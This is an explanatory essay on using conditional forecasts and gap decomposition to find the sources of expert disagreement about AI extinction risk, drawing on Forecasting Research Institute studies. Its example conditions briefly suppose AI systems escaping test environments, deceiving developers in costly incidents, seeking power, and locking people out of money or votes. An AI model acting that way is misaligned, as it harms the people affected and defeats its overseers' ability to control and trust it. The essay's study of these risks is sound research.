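# Conditional forecasts as a test of whether disagreement about AI risk is empirical

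## The disagreement and the question the test asks

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree, often by a factor of ten or more, about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives such an outcome, assuming that another event, usually a nearer one, has happened. Researchers can collect conditional forecasts from both sides to try to find out why they disagree. The two sides may expect different things to happen over the next few years, or they may expect much the same things but draw different conclusions from them about the risk.

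The best-known measurement of the gap comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts in fields that bear on human survival and "superforecasters", generalists with an outstanding record on short-range questions. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the organizers planned to let the two groups talk and to pay prizes for accuracy, and expected the combination of expert knowledge and forecasting skill to produce a good estimate.

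The two groups did not reach agreement on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* also includes these figures. The tournament also had a question about "catastrophe", meaning the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, for which the AI experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%.

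Months of argument moved neither group much toward the other. Yet the experts and the superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the short term, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the report on a follow-up study that the institute ran in 2023. If two groups expect a similar next few years and still differ eightfold about extinction by 2100, living through those years may not bring them together. The tournament's short-term record doesn't favor either group, since they were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

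### The estimates in 2026

Participants made their last revisions to the 2022 forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute again asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years.

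This time the question came with scenarios attached. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for a world of slow AI progress, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and for a world of rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks:

| AI kills more than 10% of people | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
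|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The difference between these figures and the experts' 12% in 2022 doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the panel is different and each 2026 answer is conditional on a particular pace of progress. The institute's summary gives no separate superforecaster median for this question, so the closest superforecaster figure is still the 2.13% from 2022.

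The two groups' forecasts are close where the summary reports both. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, even though superforecasters had the lower estimate of extinction risk in 2022. The groups are also close on capabilities. In a survey wave a month earlier, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both gave a median probability of 80% that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work). If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

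Surveys of AI researchers at large give higher figures, though for a broader outcome. AI Impacts asks about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. In its 2023 survey the median answer was 5%. The next round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, as Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* This range is wider than the gap between the two tournament groups.

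Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to people who had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard, and their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band. Smaller polls find the same lack of consensus among specialists. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Three mathematics professors answered between 60% and 80%, others called the risk low, and a third group said they knew too little to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

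The argument has also become public. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. His statement prompted the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). For comparison, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project that uses AI systems as forecasters, currently estimates the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050 (Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026).

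Such numbers can be compared only if they refer to the same event. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study published in June 2026, experts gave 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, which sounds far more alarming than anything in the LEAP table. But IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the study set the threshold for catastrophe at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or very large damage to democracy or privacy. A tenth of humanity, by comparison, is around 800 million people. Some of the apparent disagreement about AI risk probably comes from people answering different questions, and later analysis cannot correct for that.

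### Three places a disagreement can come from

If the definitions match and the gap remains, it matters whether the gap is empirical, meaning that observation could narrow it. A government that delays regulation until there is more evidence assumes that the evidence will change somebody's estimate. If nothing that could happen by 2030 would change either side's estimate, the government will get the same split advice then as it gets today.

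One possible source of the gap is differing *forecasts of events*, such as whether AI systems will be able to run a cyberattack unaided by some date, or whether governments will step in. These differences get settled when the date comes. A single forecast of disaster can also depend on such predictions without stating them. In a comment on Hanania's article, one reader points out that some low forecasts of disaster surely allow for the chance that governments will ban or curb the technology. A person who reads such a forecast as a reason not to regulate AI has misunderstood it.

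*General assumptions about how the world works* are harder to test. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, skeptics about AI risk tend to see change as gradual and the world as resilient, while concerned experts expect more abrupt shifts, and people also differ over how well humanity can coordinate to regulate AI. These are still beliefs about facts, and one side may well be right and the other wrong. But no single event in the next few years would test assumptions this broad, and the assumptions affect how people interpret each event. If an AI system breaks out of its test environment, a person who expects abrupt change may see an early case of lost control, while a person who thinks the world is resilient may see a fault that engineers found and fixed.

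People also disagree about *values*: how much risk is acceptable, for what benefit, and who may impose it on whom. Observation can't settle these questions. Two people can agree on a 1% chance of extinction and still disagree about whether to keep building AI. People with very different forecasts can also agree on policy. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a skeptic in the 2023 study who saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying, because they considered both far too high.

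Caring more about extinction is not a reason to think it more likely, but in practice people's values may affect the probabilities they give. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed for the Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), calls predictions "wishful", meaning that what people desire influences what they expect. She thinks that differences in appetite for risk contribute to the split over AI but don't fully explain it. She also raises the possibility that some people don't believe the numbers they give and are using them, at least partly, as marketing.

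### Conditional probability and the three numbers

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research popularized forecasting tournaments, dealt with vague predictions by making them measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford observes that waiting is a poor method when the prediction is that everyone will die. Conditional forecasts get around this by tying the probability of the distant disaster to something people will be able to observe within a few years.

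A conditional probability is the probability of one thing if another is true. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* contrasts an ordinary forecasting question, whether the Democrats will win the next election, with a conditional one, how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Suppose a voter gives the Democrats a 50% chance of winning, and puts the chance of a crash at 14% if they win and 6% if they lose. Her overall estimate is the average, 10%. Her neighbor's estimate is also 10%, but it doesn't depend on who wins. Asking them only about the chance of a crash before the election wouldn't reveal this difference, but once the result is known, her estimate will change to 14% or 6% and his will stay at 10%.

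The voter may think a crash is more likely if the Democrats win because a weak economy would both help them and frighten investors, not because their win would *cause* a crash. This is a serious limitation when choosing policies, since a policymaker wants to know what an action would bring about. It matters less when studying disagreement, because the aim is to learn what a person would conclude from a piece of news, and news can be evidence about a disaster without causing it.

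Applied to AI risk, the method needs two events. The *ultimate question*, written U, is the distant outcome in dispute, for example whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (in the 2023 study, extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover). The *condition*, written C, is a specified development that may or may not occur; the institute's reports call it a "crux". It might be that by 2030 an independent evaluator finds an AI system able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researcher then asks each person for three numbers:

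- P(C), the probability that the condition occurs;
- P(U|C), the probability of the catastrophe if the condition occurs;
- P(U|not-C), the probability of the catastrophe if it does not.

The LEAP experts' 2% and 10% for 2100 are conditional forecasts in this sense. The condition is the pace of AI progress up to 2030, although it has several scenarios, including slow and rapid progress, instead of a yes or no answer. The median expert evidently thinks we will learn a good deal about the rest of the century from the next few years.

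Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, that probabilities of AI catastrophe come from no validated model or method and make vague intuitions look precise. They may be right, and conditional probabilities of catastrophe are no better grounded than unconditional ones. But a researcher can compare two people's answers if the answers express what each person actually thinks and are steady enough for the difference between P(U|C) and P(U|not-C) to be meaningful, even if neither person is accurate about the year 2100. These conditions are still demanding, particularly for someone whose estimates are all fractions of a percent.

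The claim behind the test is that these numbers measure how much of a disagreement about U comes from different forecasts of C and how much from different views of what C would mean. Two limiting cases illustrate this, using invented figures for Ann, who is worried about AI, and Ben, who is not.

Suppose Ann and Ben both give the catastrophe a 20% chance if C occurs and a 1% chance if it does not, but Ann thinks C is 90% likely and Ben thinks it is 5% likely. Weighting these conditional forecasts by the chance that C does or does not occur gives Ann an overall forecast of about 18% and Ben one of about 2%. The gap of 16 percentage points comes entirely from their forecasts of C. Once C is settled, they should agree, at 20% if it occurred and 1% if it did not.

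Suppose instead that their conditional forecasts are *flat*, meaning that each person's two numbers are equal or nearly so. Ann says 18% whether or not C occurs, and Ben says 2% either way. Their overall figures and the gap between them are the same as before. But learning whether C occurs would not change the gap, even if they had disagreed beforehand about how likely C was.

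## How to split a disagreement into its parts

Ann and Ben's disagreement had a single source in each version of the example. Most real pairs differ on all three numbers at once, and it takes a little algebra to say how much of their gap comes from each difference. The algebra starts from the weighted average that produced Ann's 18% and Ben's 2%, which probability theorists call the *law of total probability*:

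P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not-C) × P(U|not-C)

Either C occurs or it doesn't, so every way for the catastrophe to happen falls under one of the two terms. Since P(not-C) is just 1 − P(C), the equation links four unknowns, and any three of them usually fix the fourth. Rosenberg and colleagues relied on this in the 2023 study. They asked participants for P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), and calculated the remaining number themselves:

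P(U|not-C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / P(not-C)

In one of their illustrations, a person gives the catastrophe a 20% chance, C a 35% chance, and the catastrophe a 28% chance if C occurs. Worlds with C contribute 9.8 of the 20 percentage points (35% of 28%). That leaves 10.2 points for the 65% of worlds without C, so the chance of the catastrophe if C does not occur, P(U|not-C), is 10.2/65, or about 15.7%.

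The same formula can show that someone's answers are inconsistent. If someone puts U at 1%, C at 10% and P(U|C) at 15%, the worlds with C contribute 1.5 percentage points to U, which is more than their total for U. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, treats such a mismatch as useful information. In an example there, an expert starts with a rough 10% for U, thinks through a related event, and learns that their own estimates for the pieces add up to 13%.

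### Dividing the gap between two people

The method for splitting a gap between two weighted averages comes from demography. *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) traces it to a 1955 paper by Evelyn Kitagawa, who worked on questions such as how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from their different ages. A population's overall death rate is an average of the death rates at each age, weighted by the share of people of that age. One population may have the higher rate because it has more old people, or because people of the same age die more often there. With forecasts, P(C) and P(not-C) replace the age shares, and the conditional forecasts replace the death rates at each age.

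The derivation needs one identity. The difference between two products, xy and x′y′, equals the difference in x times the average y, plus the difference in y times the average x. (Multiply it out and the cross terms cancel.) Applying this to both terms of the law of total probability and collecting the pieces gives the gap in P(U) as the sum of three parts:

- the difference in P(C) × (average P(U|C) − average P(U|not-C))
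- the difference in P(U|C) × average P(C)
- the difference in P(U|not-C) × average P(not-C)

Each "difference" is one person's number minus the other's, always in the same order, and each "average" is the midpoint of their two numbers. The top line is the part of the gap due to different forecasts of C. It contains a subtraction because a person who gives C ten points more must give not-C ten points less. The other two lines together are the part due to different conditional forecasts. The three lines add up exactly to the gap.

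### Three pairs at 1% and 40%

The three pairs below have the same overall disagreement. The figures for Alice and Bob come from a footnote by Rosenberg and colleagues, in which C is AI causing "transformative" economic growth by 2030. The other two pairs are invented.

| | P(C) | U if C occurs | U if C does not occur | U overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Bob | 44% | 90% | 0.7% | 40% |
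| Carol | 20% | 2% | 0.75% | 1% |
| Dan | 20% | 60% | 35% | 40% |
| Erin | 5% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Frank | 70% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The decomposition gives these results, in percentage points:

| | Gap from P(C) | Gap from conditional forecasts | Gap after C occurs | Gap after C fails to occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 38.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Carol and Dan | 0 | 39 | 58 | 34.25 |
| Erin and Frank | 0 | 39 | 39 | 39 |

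Alice and Bob differ by 43 points on P(C). Their average P(U|C) is 90% and their average P(U|not-C) is 0.4%, so the top line of the formula is 43% of 89.6 points, or 38.5 points. The remaining half point comes from the small difference between 0.1% and 0.7%. They disagree about how likely the economic growth is but agree almost completely about what it would mean. They can also say today what would change their minds. If the growth arrives, Alice will go from 1% to 90% and Bob from 40% to 90%. If it doesn't, Bob will drop to 0.7%, within a point of Alice.

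Carol and Dan both give C a 20% chance, so the top line is zero. Both would still learn something from C. Carol's estimate would rise from 1% to 2% if C occurs and fall to 0.75% if it doesn't, while Dan's would rise from 40% to 60% or fall to 35%. The gap between them, now 39 percentage points, would widen to 58 or narrow to 34.25. Weighted by the 20% and 80% probabilities, those two gaps average 39, so neither Carol nor Dan should expect C to bring them closer together.

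The result depends a little on whether we compare the estimates by ratio or by percentage points. Dan's estimate is 40 times Carol's now, 30 times hers if C occurs and about 47 times hers if it does not. So if C occurs, their estimates move slightly closer in ratio but further apart in percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's measures, value of information and value of discrimination, use logarithms because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

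Erin and Frank have flat conditional forecasts, as Ann and Ben did in the second version of their example. They stay at 1% and 40% whether or not C happens. Their probabilities for C differ by 65 points (5% against 70%), but this adds nothing to the gap because the formula multiplies that difference by zero. Flat forecasts on a single condition may only mean that the condition was irrelevant, although flatness across many well-chosen ones would suggest a deeper difference of outlook.

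The decomposition gives Carol and Dan the same split as Erin and Frank, zero and 39. Only the conditional forecasts show that one pair responds to C and the other does not, so anyone who runs the test should publish all three numbers for each person alongside the split.

### What the split leaves open

Using the pair's averages as weights is a convention, and for some pairs the choice of weights greatly changes the result. Suppose a skeptic gives C 10%, with conditional forecasts of 5.5% and 0.5%, and a concerned person gives C 60%, with conditional forecasts of 60% and 10%. Their overall estimates are also 1% and 40%. If the skeptic adopted the concerned person's forecast of C but kept their own conditional forecasts, their estimate would rise by 2.5 points, to 3.5%. If the concerned person instead adopted the skeptic's forecast of C, their estimate would fall by 25 points, to 15%. The difference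 over C therefore accounts for either 2.5 or 25 points of the gap, depending on whose conditional forecasts we hold fixed. Kitagawa's averages give the midpoint, 13.75 points.

She also had a three-part version, as Oaxaca and Sierminska explain, which reports the overlap as a separate interaction term. Here that term would be 22.5 points, more than half the gap. It exists only because the two people differ on both things at once, and there is no arithmetical way to assign it to one difference or the other. For a pair like this, it seems more honest to report the range than the midpoint.

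A part can also be negative. If the more worried person thinks C, a dangerous development, is less likely than the skeptic does, then getting them to agree on C without changing their conditional forecasts would widen their disagreement about U.

The formula also has to be applied to each person's own forecasts. Group medians don't have to obey the law of total probability, because each median may come from a different participant. In the 2023 study, the concerned group's median P(C) for the condition "Evidence of misalignment" was 40%, and its median forecasts of catastrophe were 20% if the condition occurred and 12% if it did not. A person who gave those three answers would have to put the overall probability of catastrophe at 15.2%, but the group's median was 25% at the start of the project and 20% at the end. It is safer to split the gap for each pair made up of one person from each group,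 and then summarize the splits.

### Why the expected change is zero

A person who has given all three numbers has also made a forecast of their own future opinion. Dan expects to be at 60% with probability 20%, and at 35% with probability 80%. The average of those is 40%, which is his present view. This holds for any coherent set of numbers, because the expected future opinion is P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not-C) × P(U|not-C), and the law of total probability says that this sum is P(U). Subtracting P(U) from each branch gives the same fact in terms of changes:

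P(C) × [P(U|C) − P(U)] + P(not-C) × [P(U|not-C) − P(U)] = 0

With C still uncertain, either both brackets are zero (the flat case) or one is positive and the other negative. In the second case, the less likely outcome brings the bigger move. Dan, who is at 40%, has a 20% chance of going up 20 points and an 80% chance of going down 5. If he expected on average to end up above 40%, he should be above 40% already. Yudkowsky concludes in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that one can legitimately look for evidence to test a theory, but never for evidence that will confirm it.

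The rule concerns the average change, so the direction of a change can be predictable, though people often think the rule means it can't be. In a 2023 essay on changing one's mind about AI risk, Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. That person is 99% sure of becoming more confident, and the 1% chance that their confidence will fall to zero balances this. Alice is similarly 99% sure that she will soon be less worried.

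A skeptic can coherently expect to become more worried for a while. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and knows that if there is no waterfall, there will be a sign to that effect at the one-mile mark. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill, so the risk of death now is 8%. There will probably be no sign, and the risk will then rise to 10%. Someone who expects very capable AI, and thinks it would probably turn out fine, may be in a similar position. Their worry should rise as the technology arrives, but only slightly, as from 8% to 10%, and not to 50%.

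There are two ways to see why breaking the rule is a mistake, and the first is to look at a track record. Denain and Steinhardt's *Beliefs Across Time* describes a forecaster who says every Monday that Friday has an 80% chance of rain, and every Tuesday that it has a 20% chance. Whatever share of Fridays turn out rainy, the Monday and Tuesday forecasts can't both match it. Well-calibrated forecasts have to form a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value.

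Nobody will ever have a track record on human extinction, so the other argument is about consistency between bets. Carlsmith imagines someone in 2023 who expects to put the chance of AI doom at 20% if a then-hypothetical GPT-6 turns out to be frighteningly smart. They agree that, if it does, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if doom comes. Then the model arrives, they feel the danger up close, and their estimate rises to 50%. They now have to sell for $30 a ticket they value at $50. Skyrms (2006) shows in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* that the martingale property follows from coherence over time, without assuming any particular model of how people revise their beliefs.

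The argument assumes that people trust their future opinions. Carlsmith's counterexample is a person afraid of flying who knows that, once on board, they will think a crash much more likely. They have no reason to raise their estimate now, because fear will cause the later opinion. A harder case appears in *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*. A man is 50–50 on whether abortion is wrong and on whether guns increase safety, and treats the questions as unrelated. He knows that he is about to form political opinions, and that nearly everyone who does so ends up believing both claims or neither. So he can foresee becoming more confident that the claims are either both true or both false. Dorst argues that rational updating can produce foreseeable shifts like this one. The critique argues against this view, as its title indicates.

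The man should raise his estimate today if he expects his future self to have learned something, but his future opinion is no evidence for him if he expects only to have absorbed a party's package of views. People dispute whether there is a third possibility. For the test, it is enough to define P(U|C) as the probability a person would assign to U after considering C as evidence, excluding the effects of panic or new friends.

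A researcher who compares forecasts before and after C should fix the date of the second forecast in advance, because choosing it afterwards makes it too easy to find a change in the desired direction. Pruss (2023) discusses a related puzzle by Alan Hájek, in which a cable technician will come after 8 a.m. and no later than 4 p.m. The customer starts at 50% for the afternoon. There is sure to be a moment just after 8 when the technician hasn't come yet, and the customer's probability for the afternoon is then above 50%. The customer can therefore be certain of a rise, but no one can name the moment beforehand. At any fixed time the rule still holds. If all arrival times are equally likely, by 10 a.m. there is a 25% chance that the afternoon is ruled out and a 75% chance that its probability has risen to two thirds, which averages to 50%.

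### The ceiling on large changes of mind

The same law limits how likely a *big* change can be. Say a person is at p, and let R be the event that their probability for U at some point reaches a higher value q. If they trust their future opinion, then P(U|R) is at least q. R is a condition like any other, so P(U) is P(R) × P(U|R) plus a term for not-R, and that second term can't be negative. It follows that p is at least P(R) × q, or

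P(R) ≤ p/q

Nobody should think they have more than a 50% chance of ever doubling their estimate, or more than a 10% chance of ever multiplying it by ten. The passenger in the boat, who has an 80% chance of going from 8% to 10%, is exactly at the limit for an increase of that size.

However good the question, a forecaster with a very low estimate must think the answer is unlikely to raise it much. Someone who starts at 0.1%, as the median skeptic did in the 2023 study, can put at most a 10% chance on their estimate rising to 1%, and at most a 0.4% chance on it rising to 25%, where the median concerned participant started. Rosenberg and colleagues list this among the possible reasons their near-term conditions explained so little of the disagreement.

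The ceiling can also show that the low estimate itself is wrong. Carlsmith describes a skeptic who puts the risk of AI doom below 0.1% because the argument for it lacks conventional academic backing, such as a paper in *Nature*. Suppose this skeptic would go above 1% on seeing such a paper, and thinks there is a 10% chance of one in the next ten years. Then their estimate should already be above 0.1%. Carlsmith found a similar problem in his own work. He had published a 5% estimate of doom by 2070, together with a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. These figures imply a risk of at most about 8% once such systems exist. He realized that he expected to be much more frightened than that when facing them, and concluded that 5% had been too low. He could also have resolved the inconsistency by lowering the 65% or by deciding not to trust his future fear.

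The bound is much looser for downward moves. Applied to the probability that the catastrophe *doesn't* happen, it shows that a person at p can assign at most a (1 − p)/(1 − r) probability to ever falling to a lower value r. The two groups' medians at the end of the 2023 study were 20% and 0.12%. Someone at 20% can coherently assign up to an 80% probability to ever falling to 0.12%, while someone at 0.12% can assign at most 0.6% to ever rising to 20%. So if concerned people say that the next few years might well change their minds, and skeptics say that almost nothing will, the difference is partly due to their starting probabilities and isn't proof that skeptics are closed-minded.

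The expected size of a change also has a limit. Learning the truth about U would move a person at p to 100% with probability p and to 0% otherwise, an average move of 2p(1 − p), and no other news can have a larger expected effect. This maximum is 0.2 percentage points for someone at 0.1% and 48 for someone at 40%. Carol expects C to move her by 0.4 points on average, out of a maximum of about 2, while Dan expects it to move him by 8, out of a maximum of 48. Relative to these limits, Carol is slightly more responsive than Dan.

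Asking about more conditions doesn't remove the limit. As Denain and Steinhardt note, if a forecaster starts at probability p, the expected sum of the squared changes in that probability is at most p(1 − p), however many times the forecaster revises it. This maximum is about 240 times as large for someone who starts at 40% as for someone who starts at 0.1%.

### A different condition gives a different split

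Nearly all of the gap between Alice and Bob comes from P(C), but that share depends on the choice of C, here transformative growth, as well as on their views. If C were a coin toss, its outcome would not change either forecast of U, so the whole gap would come from the conditional forecasts. If C were U itself, both would give conditional forecasts of 100% and 0%, and the whole gap would come from P(C). That result would only repeat that they disagree about U, so Molly bans any condition whose criteria overlap with those of the ultimate question. A condition such as "AI controls every major government by 2095" would pass that rule and still account for most of the gap between many pairs of forecasters, but it would resolve too late to be useful. A large share from P(C) is informative when C is clearly distinct from U and resolves early.

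When a pair agrees on the conditional forecasts but still disagrees about the probability of C, the researcher can run the test again with C as the question. Alice and Bob now have to explain why they put transformative growth at 1% and 44%. Let D be the condition that AI systems do most AI research by 2028. Alice gives D a 2% chance, and thinks the growth has a 40% chance if D occurs and 0.2% if not. Bob gives D an 85% chance, and thinks the growth has a 50% chance if D occurs and 10% if not. These numbers reproduce their 1% and 44%. In the decomposition, 33 of the 43 points between them come from their disagreement about how likely D is, and the other 10 from their disagreement about how likely the growth is with or without D.

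If D bears on the catastrophe only through growth, the two steps can be combined. Alice would put the catastrophe at 36% and Bob at 45% if D occurs, and they would put it at 0.3% and 9.6% if it doesn't. Either way, the gap between them would shrink from 39 percentage points to about 9, two years before the growth question resolves.

If D also matters in other ways, for example because AI-run research is harder to supervise, the researcher has to ask for the risk of catastrophe under each combination of D and C. Two conditions make four combinations, and ten make 1,024. The shares of the gap explained by separate conditions also can't be added together. In this example, growth accounts for 38.5 of the 39 points and D alone for about 30, because they are largely the same disagreement at two stages. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts on several conditions at once, so their data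 can't show how much of the gap a set of conditions would jointly explain.

The pair has a good reason to stop repeating the process when they reach an event that will soon be settled. They can also stop because their forecasts differ even when they assume the same conditions, and they can find nothing further that would bring those forecasts together.

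## Finding the conditions by interview: conditional trees

Alice and Bob's split was informative because their condition, transformative growth, mattered to both of them. Running the test therefore requires a way to find conditions that matter. The natural people to ask are the ones who disagree, but most of them don't have a list ready. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 20% has probably thought a lot about why AI is dangerous, but may never have asked which event by 2030 would raise that estimate to 30%.

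The Forecasting Research Institute designed an interview for this purpose. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes the method and a case study on AI risk that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The interviewee builds a *conditional tree*, a diagram that branches on whether certain events occur before the ultimate question is resolved, with a probability on each branch. In the case study, that question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the team counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction.

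### The interview

Each interview was one-to-one and lasted about an hour. The guide in the report's appendix sets out these steps:

1. The interviewer explains conditional trees with a picture, then asks for the interviewee's probability of U without asking for reasons.
2. The interviewee describes the main forces that could raise or lower the risk over the next few decades.
3. The interviewee spends five to ten minutes naming events that could occur by a first date, usually 2030, and would raise the forecast a lot. Each event must be at least 10% likely in the interviewee's own judgment.
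4. The interviewer reads the list back. The interviewee picks the best event, or joins several with "and" or "or", so long as the result is still a yes-or-no question.
5. The interviewee gives the probability of that event and a new probability of U if it happens. The interviewer adds these to a diagram on a shared screen.
6. They suppose that the event has happened and repeat steps 3 to 5 for a later date, and then for a third.

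In the interviews, the team asked for P(U|C) but left out the other half of step 5, P(C), which is needed to calculate P(U|not-C). The guide now includes both.

When asked for a starting forecast, people often say that disaster is very probable if we do nothing from now on, which is already a conditional forecast. The interviewer has to push for a single probability that accounts for whatever people will actually do. It helps to say that a rough number is fine.

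Here is a small tree for an invented interviewee, Grace, who starts at 5%:

- By 2030 an AI system deceives its developers in a costly incident (30%). Grace goes to 8%.
  - By 2050 AI systems then kill more than a million people by accident (20%). Grace goes to 20%.
  - No such accident follows (80%). Grace goes back to 5%.
- No costly deception comes to light by 2030 (70%). Grace goes to 3.7%.

Grace supplies only the starting 5% and two numbers for each event, and the law of total probability gives the rest. The three ends of the tree have probabilities of 6%, 24% and 70%, and her forecasts at those ends, weighted by these probabilities, average 5%. The path through both events has only a 6% chance as of today, but the accident still passes the 10% test because Grace judges it assuming the deception has already happened. The interview follows a single path of worsening news, so the tree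 leaves out what she would think of an accident with no earlier deception.

The 10% rule keeps people away from events that would be decisive but will almost certainly never happen. Because of the ceiling on large changes of mind, it also means that no condition can multiply a forecast by more than ten. Interviewees still leaned toward dramatic, unlikely events, and the team suspects that its technique encouraged this. The team also wonders whether 10% is too low. Experts tend to think risk events in their field are more likely than superforecasters do, so a skeptic may see a negligible chance of an event that an expert puts at just 10%.

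The team had planned to ask everyone about 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these dates didn't suit people who expected very capable AI soon, so it began letting interviewees choose their own. A few interviewees, mostly older professors, wouldn't keep to the format, and the team found their material hard or impossible to turn into questions. The hour-long interviews were also too short for everything planned, though dropping the third event would save 10 to 15 minutes.

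### From interview notes to a group tree

The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. It found the experts through its funders and its own contacts. Thirteen of the experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%, so the conditions came mainly from people worried about AI. The team included the superforecasters partly to balance this.

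Staff then turned the interviewees' ideas into questions that someone could later settle. One expert had described a warning shot in which AI locks many people out of some important part of administrative life and does significant harm, and the response is inadequate. The finished question, "administrative disempowerment", has five possible triggers by 2030. One is that AI systems block at least 1% of a country's population from a substantial part of their money for a year. Another is that they stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a democracy from voting in a national election. The finished question omits the inadequate response, although that may have been much of what worried the expert.

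The interviews produced 75 questions, some of which the team never finished writing. Eight superforecasters screened them, spending about a minute on each. Five colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views well also picked the questions they thought those experts would value. This second screen worked poorly, since the experts themselves found the colleagues' picks no more informative than the other questions. As a check, the team had also drawn two questions at random from those that both screens ranked in the bottom half. The experts rated one of these, about AI systems buying goods unaided, second among the 2030 questions, so the screening may well have discarded other good conditions.

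The same eight superforecasters then rated the surviving questions at a suggested pace of 20 minutes per question. All eight put the probability of extinction at or below about 1% and had taken part in the institute's 2023 study. Eleven concerned experts rated random subsets of three or six questions because they had less time.

A tree requires knowing what a person would think if two of the events happened, which separate ratings can't show. The team took four questions that the superforecasters had rated highly. Seven of the superforecasters then gave the probability of each of the sixteen possible combinations of answers, and of extinction given that combination. Their joint forecast of extinction was 0.94%. It rose to 6.21% if experts judged extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030 and AI caused mass deaths by 2050. They put the chance of both at 2.82%. If neither happened, the forecast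 fell by about half. If all four events occurred, it would be 10.7 times the original 0.94%, and if none did, 0.3 times.

The starting figure had been only 0.25% in the main survey of July 2023. Two participants raised their estimates before the last survey in early 2024, one from 1% to 4.2%. Events in between or the exercise itself may have caused this. If going through scenarios changes people's starting forecasts, a researcher should ask for P(U) again at the end.

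The team didn't ask the concerned experts about combinations, so there is no comparable tree for them.

### How informative the questions were

The team scored each question by *percent of maximum* (POM). POM is how much a rater expects to learn about U from the answer, as a share of what they would learn by finding out U itself. The table gives average scores for some of the questions. The last two questions come from forecasting platforms.

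| Condition | Date | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI system | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Extinction-level pathogens judged feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
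| High AI spending, alignment hard, little political attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces it has solved superintelligence alignment | 2027 | 0.28% | not asked |
| Machine matches graduate students in a two-hour exam | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

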